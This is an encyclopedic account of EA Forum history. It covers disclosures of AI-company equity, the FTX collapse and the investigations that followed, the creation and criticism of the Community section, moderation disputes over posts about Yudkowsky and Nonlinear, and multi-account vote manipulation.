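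Joe Carlsmith disclosed Anthropic equity and other AI-related shares in his LessWrong post *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*. He planned to stay financially comfortable even if they lost value, but recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter asked why he would take equity at all, when his job might require him to say that a model was unsafe to train or release.

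These disclosures were voluntary. Several Forum users state their employer when they comment on Anthropic, but people rarely mention their investments, and nobody seems to have counted how many users have any. The commenter who replied to Jenn suggested that organisations should at least publish how much of their funding comes from people with large stakes in AI. Another user called that the "bare minimum" and thought individuals should start disclosing their investments too. Transformer's article about the Anthropic donations disclosed that Kaufman had donated to its publisher.

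## The FTX collapse on the Forum

Effective altruists had previously counted on the fortune of one company, FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm that was supposed to be separate. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX couldn't pay them. It had less than $1 billion in assets it could sell quickly and $9 billion in liabilities, according to a newspaper report listed in EA Forum's *FTX collapse*. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy for misusing customers' deposits and deceiving investors and lenders. In March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

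### Bankman-Fried's ties to the movement

William MacAskill met Bankman-Fried in 2013 and persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give the money away, which effective altruists call "earning to give". While working at the trading firm Jane Street, Bankman-Fried became one of CEA's largest donors and provided at least 10% of what 80,000 Hours raised in its first six years. He then worked for CEA for about two months and sat on its board until 2019.

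Bankman-Fried started Alameda in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been CEA's chief executive. Two donors from the movement supplied the early money, and nearly all the first employees were effective altruists, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023).

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead ran it, and MacAskill was on the team. The team hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. EA Forum's *Future Fund* (2022) puts its grants at about $100 million, while TIME says it gave more than $160 million to EA causes. It was one of the largest funders of AI safety. Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants (updated)* (2022) reports that it also supported philosophers working on AI and the long-term future. CEA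 received $13.9 million.

### November 2022

On 10 November the Forum team added a notice to its entry on the Future Fund, warning that the page would probably be wrong for a while because events were moving too fast. The same day, Karnofsky (2022), then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, posted *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*. He condemned fraud and rejected "the ends justify the means" as an excuse for it. He also expected longtermist funders to become more selective now that there was less money.

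The Future Fund's team of five also resigned that day. They wrote that they doubted the legitimacy of the business that had funded their grants, and that they would probably be unable to honour many of their commitments. Reynolds (2022) noted in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that a journalist had posted their letter on Twitter. The Forum version, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner et al., 2022), had 288 comments at a later count.

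The fund's former team gave grantees an email address and offered to answer questions in their own time. Some grantees had lost money they were relying on for salaries. Others worried about clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's administrators try to recover money it paid out before it failed. A researcher who had already spent a $50,000 grant on living costs might have to repay it. One Forum post was about these legal concerns.

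The Forum had already been growing fast, and its readership and most other measures of its use peaked when FTX collapsed. Posts about the community drew so much of the attention that the Forum's team later gave them their own section.

On 14 November, Fodor (2022) argued in *The FTX crisis highlights a deeper cultural problem within EA* that the disaster was part of a pattern. Fodor had no inside knowledge of FTX, but listed earlier failures at organisations in or near the movement. Weak financial oversight at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, had led to the theft of over $100,000 in 2009. CEA had kept poor records and changed executives too often between 2016 and 2019, and 80,000 Hours' financial records had been inadequate in 2018. Fodor thought effective altruists gave governance too little status compared with philosophy and strategy.

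Readers evidently approved of the post, which got 452 karma. Its weakness is that better bookkeeping at CEA wouldn't have uncovered a theft at FTX. Good governance could still have limited CEA's dependence on FTX, or at least made someone responsible for checking a major donor.

The leaders did not give a quick account of the collapse. On 18 November, in *My takes on the FTX situation will (mostly) be cold, not hot*, Karnofsky (2022) wrote that he wanted a public discussion of what had gone wrong but did not want to rush it.

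### What former Alameda staff revealed

The most informative early discussion was in the comments on the resignation post. A user asked about Kerry Vaughan's claim on Twitter that effective altruists had covered up earlier misconduct by Bankman-Fried. Vaughan replied on the Forum that friends at Alameda had told him the firm mixed investors' money with its own, and that Bankman-Fried had registered himself as the sole owner despite an agreement to share ownership. Many of the staff had left together in 2018. Vaughan believed that this was widely known among EA leaders, but did not claim that anyone had known about the later fraud.

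An anonymous former employee thought Vaughan's summary was inaccurate and saw "no elaborate conspiracy". Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer whom Vaughan had quoted, replied that the main problem had never been Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk. She said he had shown a flagrant disregard for legal safeguards and thought rules did not apply to him. Bouscal also withdrew her claim that departing staff had signed agreements not to criticise the firm. After two colleagues disputed it and she checked her records, she decided she had probably misremembered.

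Bouscal also said that Alameda had handled money badly. She thought it had made $10 million to $30 million by exploiting the difference in bitcoin's price between Japan and other countries, and had then lost most of this through bad trades and carelessness. In one case, nobody noticed that several transfers had never arrived until the coins had lost about 90% of their value. She stressed that all this was from memory and could be substantially wrong in the details.

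It was harder to establish what the leaders had known. One commenter had asked people in 2021 whether Bankman-Fried kept his agreements and heard only that Alameda had been through a hard break-up. Vaughan found this credible and accepted that probably fewer leaders had known the details than he had thought, but he was still confident that Beckstead and MacAskill had known about the broken agreement.

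Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, had asked people about Bankman-Fried. Almost all of them told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied substantially more than most people, though none expected fraud on this scale. Habryka had also objected privately when people praised Bankman-Fried's frugality, because he knew that Bankman-Fried lived in one of the most expensive properties in the Bahamas.

Lightcone had nevertheless taken Future Fund money. Habryka defended accepting grants from people whose values one dislikes, provided one still criticises them, but he admitted the money had made him more hesitant to speak out. Another user suggested that grantees publicly state any reservations when they receive a grant, so that accepting it doesn't look like an endorsement.

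These accounts appeared on the Forum before the press had covered the subject in much detail. On 18 November, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) reported that CEA's trustees had considered allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda and taken no action, according to one person with knowledge of the discussions.

### TIME's report and the replies

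In March 2023 Alter, a TIME journalist, published much stronger evidence, based on accounts from seven people and documents from the time. According to four of those people and emails TIME reviewed, at least three people had personally warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. Sources said Beckstead and Karnofsky had also received warnings.

One of the documents was a plan for a confrontation in April 2018, when four Alameda executives tried to make Bankman-Fried resign. They accused him of "gross negligence" and misreporting numbers, and wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, so they left, along with about half of Alameda's 30 employees. In an email that TIME also saw, a person who had raised concerns directly with MacAskill wrote that he had dismissed them as "rumor".

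TIME reported that none of its sources had warned of a specific crime or foreseen a fraud this large, and that nobody alleged that EA leaders had done anything criminal. Prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019, after most of the warnings. The warnings are therefore mainly evidence about whether leaders should have promoted Bankman-Fried as they did. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to him. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

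MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an investigation that Effective Ventures had commissioned. CEA did not explain why Bankman-Fried had left its board. Young's Forum post, *Time Article Discussion*, drew 175 comments. Habryka had made his own enquiries and thought TIME's report was basically correct. Karnofsky replied that he could not remember Mac Aulay contacting him and found no sign of it in his email, but he wasn't confident that it hadn't happened.

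Bouscal had told TIME that MacAskill "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a 2018 phone call. Bouscal was with Mac Aulay during the call. One commenter found this very worrying but noted that a lot depended on what "basically" meant. Another thought it had been reasonable to distrust both sides of the dispute. Bouscal had also said that every other long-time effective altruist at Alameda had left over the same concerns, and someone named an obvious exception, Caroline Ellison, who later became the firm's chief executive.

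The hardest question was whether these problems had looked unusual. Some users compared them to the ruthlessness of other famous founders. Bouscal found this comparison tiresome, since many of those who left had worked at start-ups and had said at the time that Alameda was different. She added that Bankman-Fried was not yet one of the world's richest people when they first warned others, and might never have become one if leaders had listened. West (2023), who had also left, wrote in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article* that he had considered Alameda a failure by the time he left. Its later success might therefore have surprised even those who knew its faults.

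The *Time Article Discussion* thread also shows how easily someone could miss a warning sign. One user had met a former Alameda employee in 2021 who believed that FTX was Alameda's new name. The user found this alarming because the companies said they were separate. Habryka replied that he had known the two companies were very close, but hadn't realised that the public didn't know or that it mattered much legally.

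Other comments were less reliable. One user wrote that the organisers of a 2022 EA conference had distributed hundreds of stickers saying "what would SBF do?". Other users explained that an attendee had printed the stickers. The user corrected the comment and later said they regretted it.

Users also argued about whether MacAskill and Beckstead should stay on the boards of Effective Ventures, where both had stepped back from decisions about FTX. Jack Lewars, who had recruited about 20 charity trustees, wanted more lawyers, accountants and governance experts. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, agreed that outside skills were useful but thought most trustees needed to be deeply committed to EA's principles, because a board has complete legal control of its charity. One commenter suggested a compromise in which a board of nine would have six members chosen mainly for their commitment and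 three for their expertise.

MacAskill eventually left the UK board, which lincolnq announced in *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK*. By July 2024, everyone who had been on the boards when FTX failed had left.

### Measuring the damage

In June 2023 West, by then CEA's interim managing director, wrote that FTX did not seem to have affected attitudes to EA very much overall. He drew on surveys of people in the movement, students and the public. Few outsiders had heard of effective altruism, and about 99% of Americans who had heard of it did not mention FTX.

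People inside the movement were less forgiving. In a December 2022 survey by Rethink Priorities and CEA, 30% said they had substantially lost trust in EA's leaders or public figures, and 38% were less likely to associate with EA. Average satisfaction had fallen by 0.5 to 1 point, to about 7.5 out of 10.

*How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2023) looked at what people had done since the collapse, using data mostly from CEA's public dashboards.

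| Measure | Before the collapse | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EA Newsletter subscribers | Up 289 a month | Down 153 a month |
| Monthly donors to EA Funds | More than a year earlier in every month | 10–20% fewer than a year earlier |
| New Giving What We Can pledges | – | About 70% fewer in 2023 than in 2022 |
| Logged-in Forum users | Up 143% in the year to October 2022 | No change in the year to August 2023 |

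These figures make West's summary look too optimistic, but they don't show how much of the damage came from the scandal itself. FTX had paid for some of the movement's growth, so the loss of its money could have reduced recruitment even if nobody had become disillusioned. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had brought unusual publicity in the summer of 2022, and several other controversies followed early in 2023. The author acknowledged that the causes still had to be separated.

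A commenter suggested that falling cryptocurrency prices and high inflation might explain the drop in donations. Someone replied that both had begun long before November 2022, when the number of donors suddenly started to fall. This argument is persuasive for donations but less so for Forum activity, which was likely to decline somewhat after such an extraordinary month. 80,000 Hours later shared its own figures, which showed little sign of damage.

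In the autumn of 2023, Bankman-Fried's trial was about to begin, and some people had asked Ben West whether they should prepare anything. In *Ben West's Shortform*, West thought the Forum itself was better off than when FTX went bankrupt, starting with its moderation team.

### Rebecca Kagan's statement

Rebecca Kagan resigned from Effective Ventures' US board in 2023. The charity's announcement, *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board*, said she disagreed with the boards' "strategy and approach" in recent months and planned to share more. It also named two new trustees. A commenter noticed that all four members of the new board were current or former employees of Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, and called this a "conflict of interest nightmare".

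Kagan did not explain publicly until spring 2024. She wrote that she had kept quiet because speaking would have had serious downsides for her and she had not expected it to make a difference. She said that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person and shown no interest in reform afterwards. She wanted an external investigation with public results, and more clarity about who leads effective altruism and what they are responsible for. Kagan had seen the boards' response from the inside, which gives her allegations weight, but her statement did not name the leaders or include documents.

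Robinson, who had become CEA's chief executive about six weeks earlier, replied that he had contacted her and considered the questions a priority. He was starting a six-week break and wanted to wait until he could answer thoroughly.

Other users argued about whether an investigation was worth the trouble. One thought rumours were a poor way to detect fraud. This user argued that a bank relying mainly on its executives hearing rumours would need proper controls, and that a study of which rumours people had heard would not provide them. Another objected that "rumour" was a misleading word for first-hand accounts of serious dishonesty. Habryka thought a detailed case study was one of the best ways to find out what should replace rumours.

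Someone else asked why charities should have spotted a fraud that professional investors missed. Part of the answer is that charities have more reason to look. Suppose an investor puts $100 into a company and thinks there is a 25% chance that it is a fraud and the money will vanish, and a 75% chance that the money will triple. The investment is worth $225 on average, so it may not be worth paying for a long inquiry. A charity funded by the company, with the same information, has a 25% chance of spending stolen money, and should care much more about whether the company is a fraud.

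### The call for an independent investigation

In July 2024 the same pseudonymous author, AnonymousEAForumAccount, posted *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, which compared the leaders' public statements with press reports. MacAskill had said he heard about the Alameda dispute only afterwards, and had described complaints about Bankman-Fried's management and taste for risk. TIME's sources said people had warned him before the April 2018 confrontation, and that the warnings were also about ethics. The author accepted that a press report might be wrong and thought an investigation could settle which account was right.

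The author also highlighted a New Yorker report that in July 2022, four months before the collapse, someone told a private Slack group of EA leaders that a government official was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. According to a participant, the response was mostly "thanks for the flag". MacAskill told the magazine he didn't recall seeing the messages. No leader had publicly explained what anyone did about the warning.

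One commenter who had worked on possible reforms doubted that anything sinister lay behind this, and said no organisation had seen it as its job to spend $60,000 or more investigating FTX. CEA was badly placed to do so because it was receiving FTX's money, and Open Philanthropy did not see itself as accountable to the wider movement. The author agreed that the problem was weak institutions, not a conspiracy, but saw little evidence that anyone had fixed them.

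The two also discussed CEA's 2021 statement that it would check its donors more carefully, which followed an earlier embarrassment over a cryptocurrency donor. The author wanted to know whether CEA had followed this policy with FTX, but doubted that the checks would have flagged Bankman-Fried.

### Which inquiries took place

There had been two formal inquiries into Effective Ventures. Neither was the broad investigation that Kagan and others wanted.

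| Who looked | What they examined | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| US prosecutors and a jury | Whether Bankman-Fried committed fraud | The trial evidence and guilty verdicts |
| Mintz, a law firm hired by Effective Ventures | Mainly the charity's legal exposure, including whether its people knew of the fraud | A short summary saying it found no evidence that they knew |
| The Charity Commission | Whether the UK trustees protected the charity's assets and governed it properly | A report finding that they met their legal duties |
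| Journalists | Who in EA had received warnings | Leaked messages, documents and interviews |

Mintz began its investigation in December 2022 and finished the following September. Kagan said that most of the results stayed private. The Charity Commission also opened an inquiry after the collapse, and said then that there was no sign of wrongdoing by the trustees. The July 2024 post says the inquiry ended in December 2023, but a CEA employee described it as still open in April 2024.

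Press reports mention two earlier inquiries by CEA, the trustees' discussion in 2018 and an internal investigation in 2019. TIME's source for the investigation was one person, who said MacAskill had helped conduct it. Habryka had never heard of it, and CEA had not confirmed that either inquiry took place. The two may be the same event, with one of the dates mistaken.

Robinson wrote in December 2023 that Effective Ventures had tightened its checks on donors, hired more lawyers and changed how its UK and US charities worked together. He planned to publish the improvements where possible so that others could use them, but seven months later AnonymousEAForumAccount had not seen them. Effective Ventures also agreed to repay money to FTX's estate. Robinson assured Forum users that none of their new donations would go towards the settlement.

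Forum users' main contribution was to collect first-hand accounts of early Alameda, compile data on the aftermath and keep asking for answers, on a site owned by one of the organisations under criticism. But nobody there exposed the fraud, and users could not compel anyone to hand over documents or answer questions.

### Why people posted anonymously or kept quiet

The former Alameda employee who disputed Vaughan's version of events posted from a throwaway account, and blamed the silence of other former staff on "the looming shitstorm over FTX". To prove they had worked there, they included the phrase "wireless mouse", which only colleagues would understand. Bouscal confirmed the phrase, but pointed out that nobody could use it again now that it was public. This was a clever way to check an anonymous witness, but readers still had to trust Bouscal.

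Others feared for their position in the movement. Vaughan, who posted under his own name, expected to make powerful enemies. Habryka said that nearly everyone who shared concerns with him before the collapse seemed afraid of retribution from Bankman-Fried and asked for confidentiality. The user who had heard that FTX was Alameda's new name admitted to staying silent partly because they feared losing status.

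People also had legal reasons not to talk about FTX. Lawyers had generally advised against it, and Alameda's bankruptcy estate had sued Beckstead, in a case dismissed in 2024. Habryka argued as early as March 2023 that the legal consequences of talking would be minor and that people were mostly avoiding stress and bad publicity. The legal risk was clearly real for someone at the Future Fund, but it is a weaker excuse for people who had only heard a warning.

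One user proposed a fund to protect people who were sued for speaking up. Another commenter, Jason, argued that it should promise to cover their legal fees but not any damages. Suppose someone has a 5% chance of winning $200,000, and a trial would cost each side $100,000. The claim is worth $10,000 on average, but the defendant might settle for $50,000 to avoid the legal bill. If a fund will pay that bill, the defendant has much less reason to settle, so the other side has little reason to sue. Promising to pay damages as well would encourage lawsuits, because plaintiffs could expect to collect more money.

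## The disputes of 2023 and the separate Community section

Effective altruists were still arguing about FTX when several other disputes began. Many were angry that Effective Ventures had bought Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford, to use for conferences. In January 2023 the philosopher Nick Bostrom apologised for a racist email he wrote in the 1990s, and people argued about both the email and the apology. In February TIME published women's accounts of sexual harassment in the movement. Users also debated polyamory and the shared houses where many effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area live.

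Threads like these could stay near the top of the front page for days, while posts about malaria or farmed animals dropped off it. The Forum team responded by giving posts about the community a separate section.

### Why community posts get so much karma

Lizka Vaintrob, who worked on the Forum at CEA, and a colleague explained the problem in January 2023. Effective altruists specialise in different causes, but nearly all of them are interested in the movement itself. Suppose 300 readers follow global health, 300 animal welfare and 300 AI, and one in ten upvotes any good post on a subject they follow. A good post about malaria would get 30 votes, while an equally good post about who gets into EA conferences would get 90. The higher score would also keep the second post on the front page for longer, where it would collect more votes.

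Posts on easy subjects have a similar advantage. Vaintrob and her colleague imagined an author whose post about a flaw in randomised trials gets a few polite comments, and whose hasty post about the Forum's font gets far more karma. The author might conclude that the community cares more about fonts.

The ten highest-scoring posts of 2022 were all about the community, although community posts received less than a third of the year's karma. Judging the Forum by its top posts would therefore give the wrong idea of what people discuss there.

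Some users saw less of a problem. One liked that a high score picks out posts a general reader will enjoy, and thought that karma often misses good specialised posts but rarely rewards bad ones. Another objected that the phrase "lowest-common-denominator" implied the popular posts were poor, with no examples of any that deserved less karma. This user feared that such language could shut down debate, especially for newcomers.

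Jason, a frequent commenter, pointed out that karma also hides disagreement. If all votes count equally, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes has the same score as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. He suggested giving votes on community posts less weight. Another user proposed ranking posts within each cause and then combining the rankings, so that the best animal welfare post of the week could rank as high as the best community post.

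### How the Community section works

The team had already tried less drastic changes. It let readers hide topics they disliked, but most never changed their settings. It also set up four small subforums, on subjects such as bioethics and forecasting, but they attracted little discussion of their own. The whole site had slightly under 10,000 monthly users at the time, and perhaps 1,000 to 3,000 of them posted or commented, so there were few people to spread across subforums.

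In February 2023 the team began a month-long test. It moved Community posts from the main list to their own section, which was further down the front page and showed only three at a time. It also removed comments on those posts from the feed of recent discussion. Readers could reverse both changes in their settings.

A post belonged in the Community section if it mattered mainly because of the EA community and had little to do with any particular field of work. A complaint about the movement's culture would go there, but a guide to careers in information security would stay in the main list. Moderators and their assistants, called facilitators, controlled the Community label because the team worried that authors would remove it from their own posts to keep them prominent, or that users would add it to posts they wanted to push down. Authors can now apply the label to their own posts when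 publishing.

### What changed after the test

In *Design changes & the community section (Forum update March 2023)*, Lizka, Stenlund and colleagues (2023) reported that people liked the change. Of 45 survey respondents, 73% rated it above the middle of a seven-point scale and 16% rated it below. The team had also interviewed at least 20 people. Engagement with Community posts had fallen by 8% from the previous month, but engagement with the whole Forum had fallen by 7%. By these figures, if people had spent 40% of their time on Community posts before the test, they would have spent 39.6% on them afterwards.

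This is an odd result for a change meant to stop community posts from crowding out the others. One commenter, Ben Millwood, noticed that people seemed to like the section because it saved them from discussions they regretted joining, yet the team was also reassured that people had barely cut back on those discussions. Another, JoshuaBlake, asked why the team had not run an A/B test, in which some users see the new design while others keep the old one. A comparison of two months can't separate the effect of the section from that of a quieter news cycle. The team had also just released a redesign of the whole site, and a developer replied that keeping the old design working alongside the new one would have made that project harder. Vaintrob regretted not having written down any predictions.

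The team kept the section and also collapsed it by default, so readers had to click to see even the three posts. By May, according to *Forum update* (2023), the share of engagement going to Community posts had "gone down a lot" from its earlier peaks. The team didn't know whether the section had caused the drop or there was less to argue about. The update's writer, who counted many community posts among their favourites, was a bit sad about the drop. The team put comments on the smaller Community posts back into the recent discussion feed, and later showed five posts in the section instead of three.

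In July Vaintrob described the Forum as healthier, partly because downvotes made up a smaller share of karma. A commenter doubted that the comparison was fair, because the preceding months had been full of scandals. But Vaintrob also had a reason for the section that didn't depend on the scandals. Among posts she had picked for the Forum's weekly email, excluding the few at the top of each list, community posts averaged about 100 karma and the others about 80. The two groups were supposed to be of similar quality, so a single list would probably still have favoured community posts.

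### Whether the section hides criticism

Arepo (2025) made the most detailed attack on the section two years later, in *The 'community' tag is problematic*. Arepo believed that CEA had introduced the tag to set aside posts about FTX, and that it now lowered the priority of other posts for no good reason. Because CEA controlled the tag, Arepo also worried that posts by CEA and its close supporters were less likely to get it.

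Arepo listed 18 recent posts and invited readers to guess which eight had the label. A retrospective on an EA summit in Santiago had it, but a reflection on EA Global London did not. Nick Laing did badly on the test, though he pointed out that Arepo had chosen hard cases, and he still wanted to keep the section. Vaidehi Agarwalla noted that an opinion piece arguing that AI safety was training too many researchers had the label, while a grantmaker's argument for bringing more people into the field did not. These examples show that moderators applied the label inconsistently, but they are too few and too carefully chosen to establish a bias towards CEA.

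Vaintrob, who had left the team by then, denied that the section was a way to separate out posts about FTX. For over a year before the test, users had been complaining that the Forum fixated on certain discussions, and the team had already lowered the ranking of community posts for new and logged-out visitors before FTX collapsed. Julia Wise added that the community section had been on a separate page in 2019. Arepo conceded that their memory of the part about FTX was probably wrong, but noted that the team had written most of its explanations during the six months of controversy that followed. Arepo still thought that the team had, in practice, been trying to make controversy less prominent.

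Vaintrob shared some of the critics' worries. She had feared at the time that the change would suppress useful criticism and that her own biases might be affecting the decision. She still often saw posts on the front page that she would have classified differently, and she wanted more discussion of the community. But overall she thought the section was probably good and that most users preferred having it.

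The team had considered keeping some organisations' updates out of the section so that readers would not miss them. It decided against this because an organisation's own news would then have appeared in the main list while criticism of it appeared further down the page. This rule about categories is some evidence that the team took the risk of bias seriously, but it does not show whether moderators applied the label evenly.

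In *Jan Kulveit's quick takes*, Kulveit complained about the Forum's decision in a borderline case. He had posted an essay about the different things people mean by "charity", and the Forum gave it the Community label, although he considered it an essay about ideas. Announcements about funding for university groups and admission to EA Global had not been given the label. Kulveit suspected that the moderators wanted people to think less about some subjects, so he removed the essay from the Forum but left it on LessWrong.

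A member of the Forum team apologised and said that a language model now did most of the labelling, with some human oversight, and made too many mistakes. Under the definition at the time, a post counted as Community if it was about effective altruism as a culture, norms the author wanted to change, or an ongoing conversation or scandal that outsiders wouldn't care about, or if it was irrelevant to someone who wants to do good effectively but has no interest in the community. The staff member added the label to the announcements but could not decide whether Kulveit's essay, which mentioned past criticisms of effective altruism, should have it. A colleague decided in Kulveit's favour.

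Kulveit thought that authors should usually decide, and that the part about scandals could easily stretch to cover any controversy. Other users have suggested independent stewards, or a language model with published instructions so that anyone could check its reasoning. Stewards would create more work for a shrinking team. Publishing a model's instructions would make mistakes easier to spot, but Will Aldred wrote in September 2025 that none of the models the team had tried was accurate enough to rely on.

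Critical posts are probably more likely than others to have the Community label, since so many of them are about the movement's norms or leaders. One user offered to check this with data from the site but doesn't seem to have done so. The label does not always make a post hard to find. A facilitator pointed out that fewer Community posts appear each day, so each can stay in its section longer. Some of the highest-scoring posts on the site still have the label, and one user told the staff, perhaps jokingly, about scrolling straight down to that section. Newcomers are less likely to do so, which the team considers a benefit.

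Community posts were separated further in July 2026, when Tremlett, in *The featured page*, excluded nearly all of them from the new selection of featured posts. The exclusion applied even to those above 100 karma, the score at which most other posts are included automatically. Tremlett reasoned that posts about the community already attract many readers because they are easier to engage with. Many critiques of CEA and the Forum would probably not qualify, although one that argued for a rival organisation could, because it might affect where people put their money.

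On leaving the same month, Cheng was sad that drama drove the most engagement and produced the lowest-quality comments. Cheng had once favoured a hands-off approach to managing the Forum but no longer trusted the community to correct itself well.

### The post about Yudkowsky

In August 2023 a user published a post attacking the reliability of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who founded LessWrong. The post was already in the Community section when the moderators also moved it to "Personal blog", the category for posts with little connection to the Forum's purpose. In a public note, they wrote only that the link to effective altruism and doing good better was "not that clear".

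Many users disagreed. Yudkowsky had persuaded a lot of people to worry about AI, so whether his judgement is reliable could affect how they spend their careers. A commenter argued that moderators should be very slow to take formal action against criticism of a prominent person if it contains a substantive argument. Some users were more annoyed that their objections went unanswered for a week.

Vaintrob then called her note "unambiguously bad". She said a colleague had suggested the move in the moderators' private chat and that she had accepted it without much thought because she wanted to avoid a delay. She moved the post back, although she was still not completely sure which category was right. She thought the larger error was leaving the categories unclear for so long. She also didn't want authors to think that calling a post criticism would protect it if it was inflammatory and misleading.

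The moderator who had pushed hardest for the move thought it was probably a mistake but not a blunder. He had spent over ten years watching people enjoy hating Yudkowsky, and admitted that this might have made him overreact. The post had also contained insults, which its author later removed. The moderator concluded that his team should have asked for those edits and left the post where it was. At one count, 22 users agreed with the moderators' note and 23 disagreed.

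The "Personal blog" label had little practical effect, because a Community post apparently looked much the same with or without it, apart from a small icon. It did more damage to trust, because readers who see moderators downgrade an attack on a famous person with a one-line explanation may suspect favouritism, even when the post stays easy to find.

The same moderator estimated that users do 99% of the moderation by voting, commenting and reporting posts. This works best when people vote honestly and have heard both sides, and both conditions were in doubt in the next big dispute.

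### The accusations against Nonlinear

Nonlinear supports AI safety projects, for example by letting people apply to many funders at once. Its founders lived and travelled together, and two employees joined them. In September 2023 Ben Pace, who had managed an office for Lightcone, published a long post on the Forum and LessWrong accusing Nonlinear of treating the two employees badly. He had become interested when the founders asked to visit the office and other people warned him about them. He then spent 100 to 200 hours investigating and spoke to 10 to 15 people.

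In December, Nonlinear replied with *Nonlinear's Evidence* (2023), which included an appendix of about 200 pages. Nonlinear presented contracts, messages and other records to argue that the accusations were false or misleading.

| Subject | Accusation reported by Pace | Nonlinear's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | One employee expected the equivalent of $75,000 a year but got $1,000 a month plus living costs | The cash was a stipend on top of travel and living costs, in a package worth about $70,000 |
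| Terms | The pay was agreed verbally, and the charity never legally employed either of them | There was a written contract, and recorded interviews show that the terms were clear |
| Isolation | The founders discouraged them from seeing family, partners and local people | A written policy encouraged them to invite friends and family, and they did |
| Retaliation | Both feared for their careers if they spoke out | Nonlinear had only warned one of them that it would tell its own side if she kept spreading falsehoods |

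Both sides agreed about the $1,000 a month but disagreed about how to value the rest, which Nonlinear put at about $58,000 a year. Pace checked some of the rent and travel costs and found the employees' doubts reasonable. A benefit can also cost an employer more than it is worth to the employee. If a company spends $2,500 a month on a room for someone who would have chosen one for $1,000, it has saved them $1,000 in rent. But someone who accepts such a package knowing the terms has less reason to complain later, so what the founders said beforehand matters a lot.

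The two sides also counted the staff differently. Nonlinear emphasised that only two of its 21 employees had complained. Pace knew of about seven people who had worked there, most of them remote interns, and the two who complained were the only ones who had worked in person. If he was right, satisfied remote workers could tell readers little about living with the founders.

Pace warned readers at the start that he had gone looking for negative information. He suggested that they first imagine how bad the worst credible stories about an organisation usually are, and then ask whether these were worse. The advice is sensible but hard to follow, since few readers know what 100 hours of searching would turn up about an ordinary small charity. One commenter later agreed with the criticism that an author can't put a disclaimer at the top and expect readers to ignore the mood of everything below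 it.

Nonlinear's reply had a similar problem, since it also showed readers material that one side had selected to discredit the other. It included a lot of private information about the former employees, which Nonlinear said it needed to explain why they would make false accusations.

### Publishing before the reply was ready

Nonlinear had asked Pace to wait a week before publishing while it gathered evidence, but he didn't. Nonlinear said he had refused even to look at what it was preparing, and it soon said it disputed 85 points in the post. One of its team said on the Forum that rebutting a single point had taken hours.

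Pace had talked to the founders for three hours about the accusations. He wrote that Nonlinear seemed to have tried to stop negative information from spreading, so he was "erring strongly on the side of sharing things". The former employees were also afraid of retaliation, and a delay would have given Nonlinear more time to pressure them. Nonlinear had threatened to sue for libel, which could look like that kind of pressure. A commenter replied that nobody should be surprised when an organisation that believes it is being libelled threatens to sue, since the threat gives the author a reason to check the facts.

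Nonlinear took three months to answer in full, so another week would not have settled the dispute. But a contract takes only a few minutes to read, and if Nonlinear had the documents it described, Pace could have corrected the most specific errors within the week and still published everything he believed. The case for refusing to wait is stronger if the employees were in real danger during that week, which readers could not judge.

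A correction months later may not reach everyone who saw the accusation. *Nonlinear (org)* (Zerner, 2023) listed the main posts about the dispute on LessWrong. Pace's post had 323 karma and 323 comments, while Nonlinear's reply had 104 karma and 171 comments. A critique of the investigation by the user TracingWoodgrains had 188 karma. TracingWoodgrains was a law student who had never heard of Pace or Nonlinear and could read the two sides together rather than three months apart. After reading the critique, one Forum user said they had seen Pace's refusal to wait as a simple mistake but now considered it "egregiously bad".

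The organisers of EA Global had also acted on concerns about Nonlinear before the dispute. They said that they had not let it give talks about its work or recruit at their conferences in 2023, and that they had been considering since May whether to stop its founders from attending. They had not announced this, so someone thinking of working for Nonlinear that summer would have had to know whom to ask. That is a good argument for publishing such concerns in some form, but not for publishing them without looking at the other side's documents.

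### Voting with more than one account

The moderators found that one person had used eight accounts to downvote posts and comments by Nonlinear and upvote criticism of it. They banned all eight accounts indefinitely. They did not say how many votes the person had cast, so nobody outside the team could tell how much the votes had distorted the discussion. Eight ordinary votes would have made little difference to the main posts, which had hundreds of points, but would have affected a comment deep in a thread much more. For example, if a comment had six genuine upvotes and three downvotes, each worth one point, eight more downvotes would reduce its score from 3 to −5, and readers would probably assume that most people disliked it.

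Other people had manipulated votes in less prominent discussions. One user voted on the same posts and comments with two accounts more than 200 times, sometimes to upvote their own comments, and got a six-month ban. Another did it 12 times in one day and got a one-month ban. In a third case, the moderators counted 13 double votes, most of them probably accidental, but the user had also pretended to be two people in the same thread and got a two-month ban.

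Votes are normally private, even from the moderators. When a pattern looks suspicious, they ask one of the Forum's engineers to search the records, and the engineer usually gives them anonymised data first. In 2023 or later, one moderator estimated that the moderators looked into someone's voting history no more than once or twice a month. They keep the details of their checks secret so that cheats can't work around them. A user suggested that publishing the checks might deter people, as warnings about speed cameras do.

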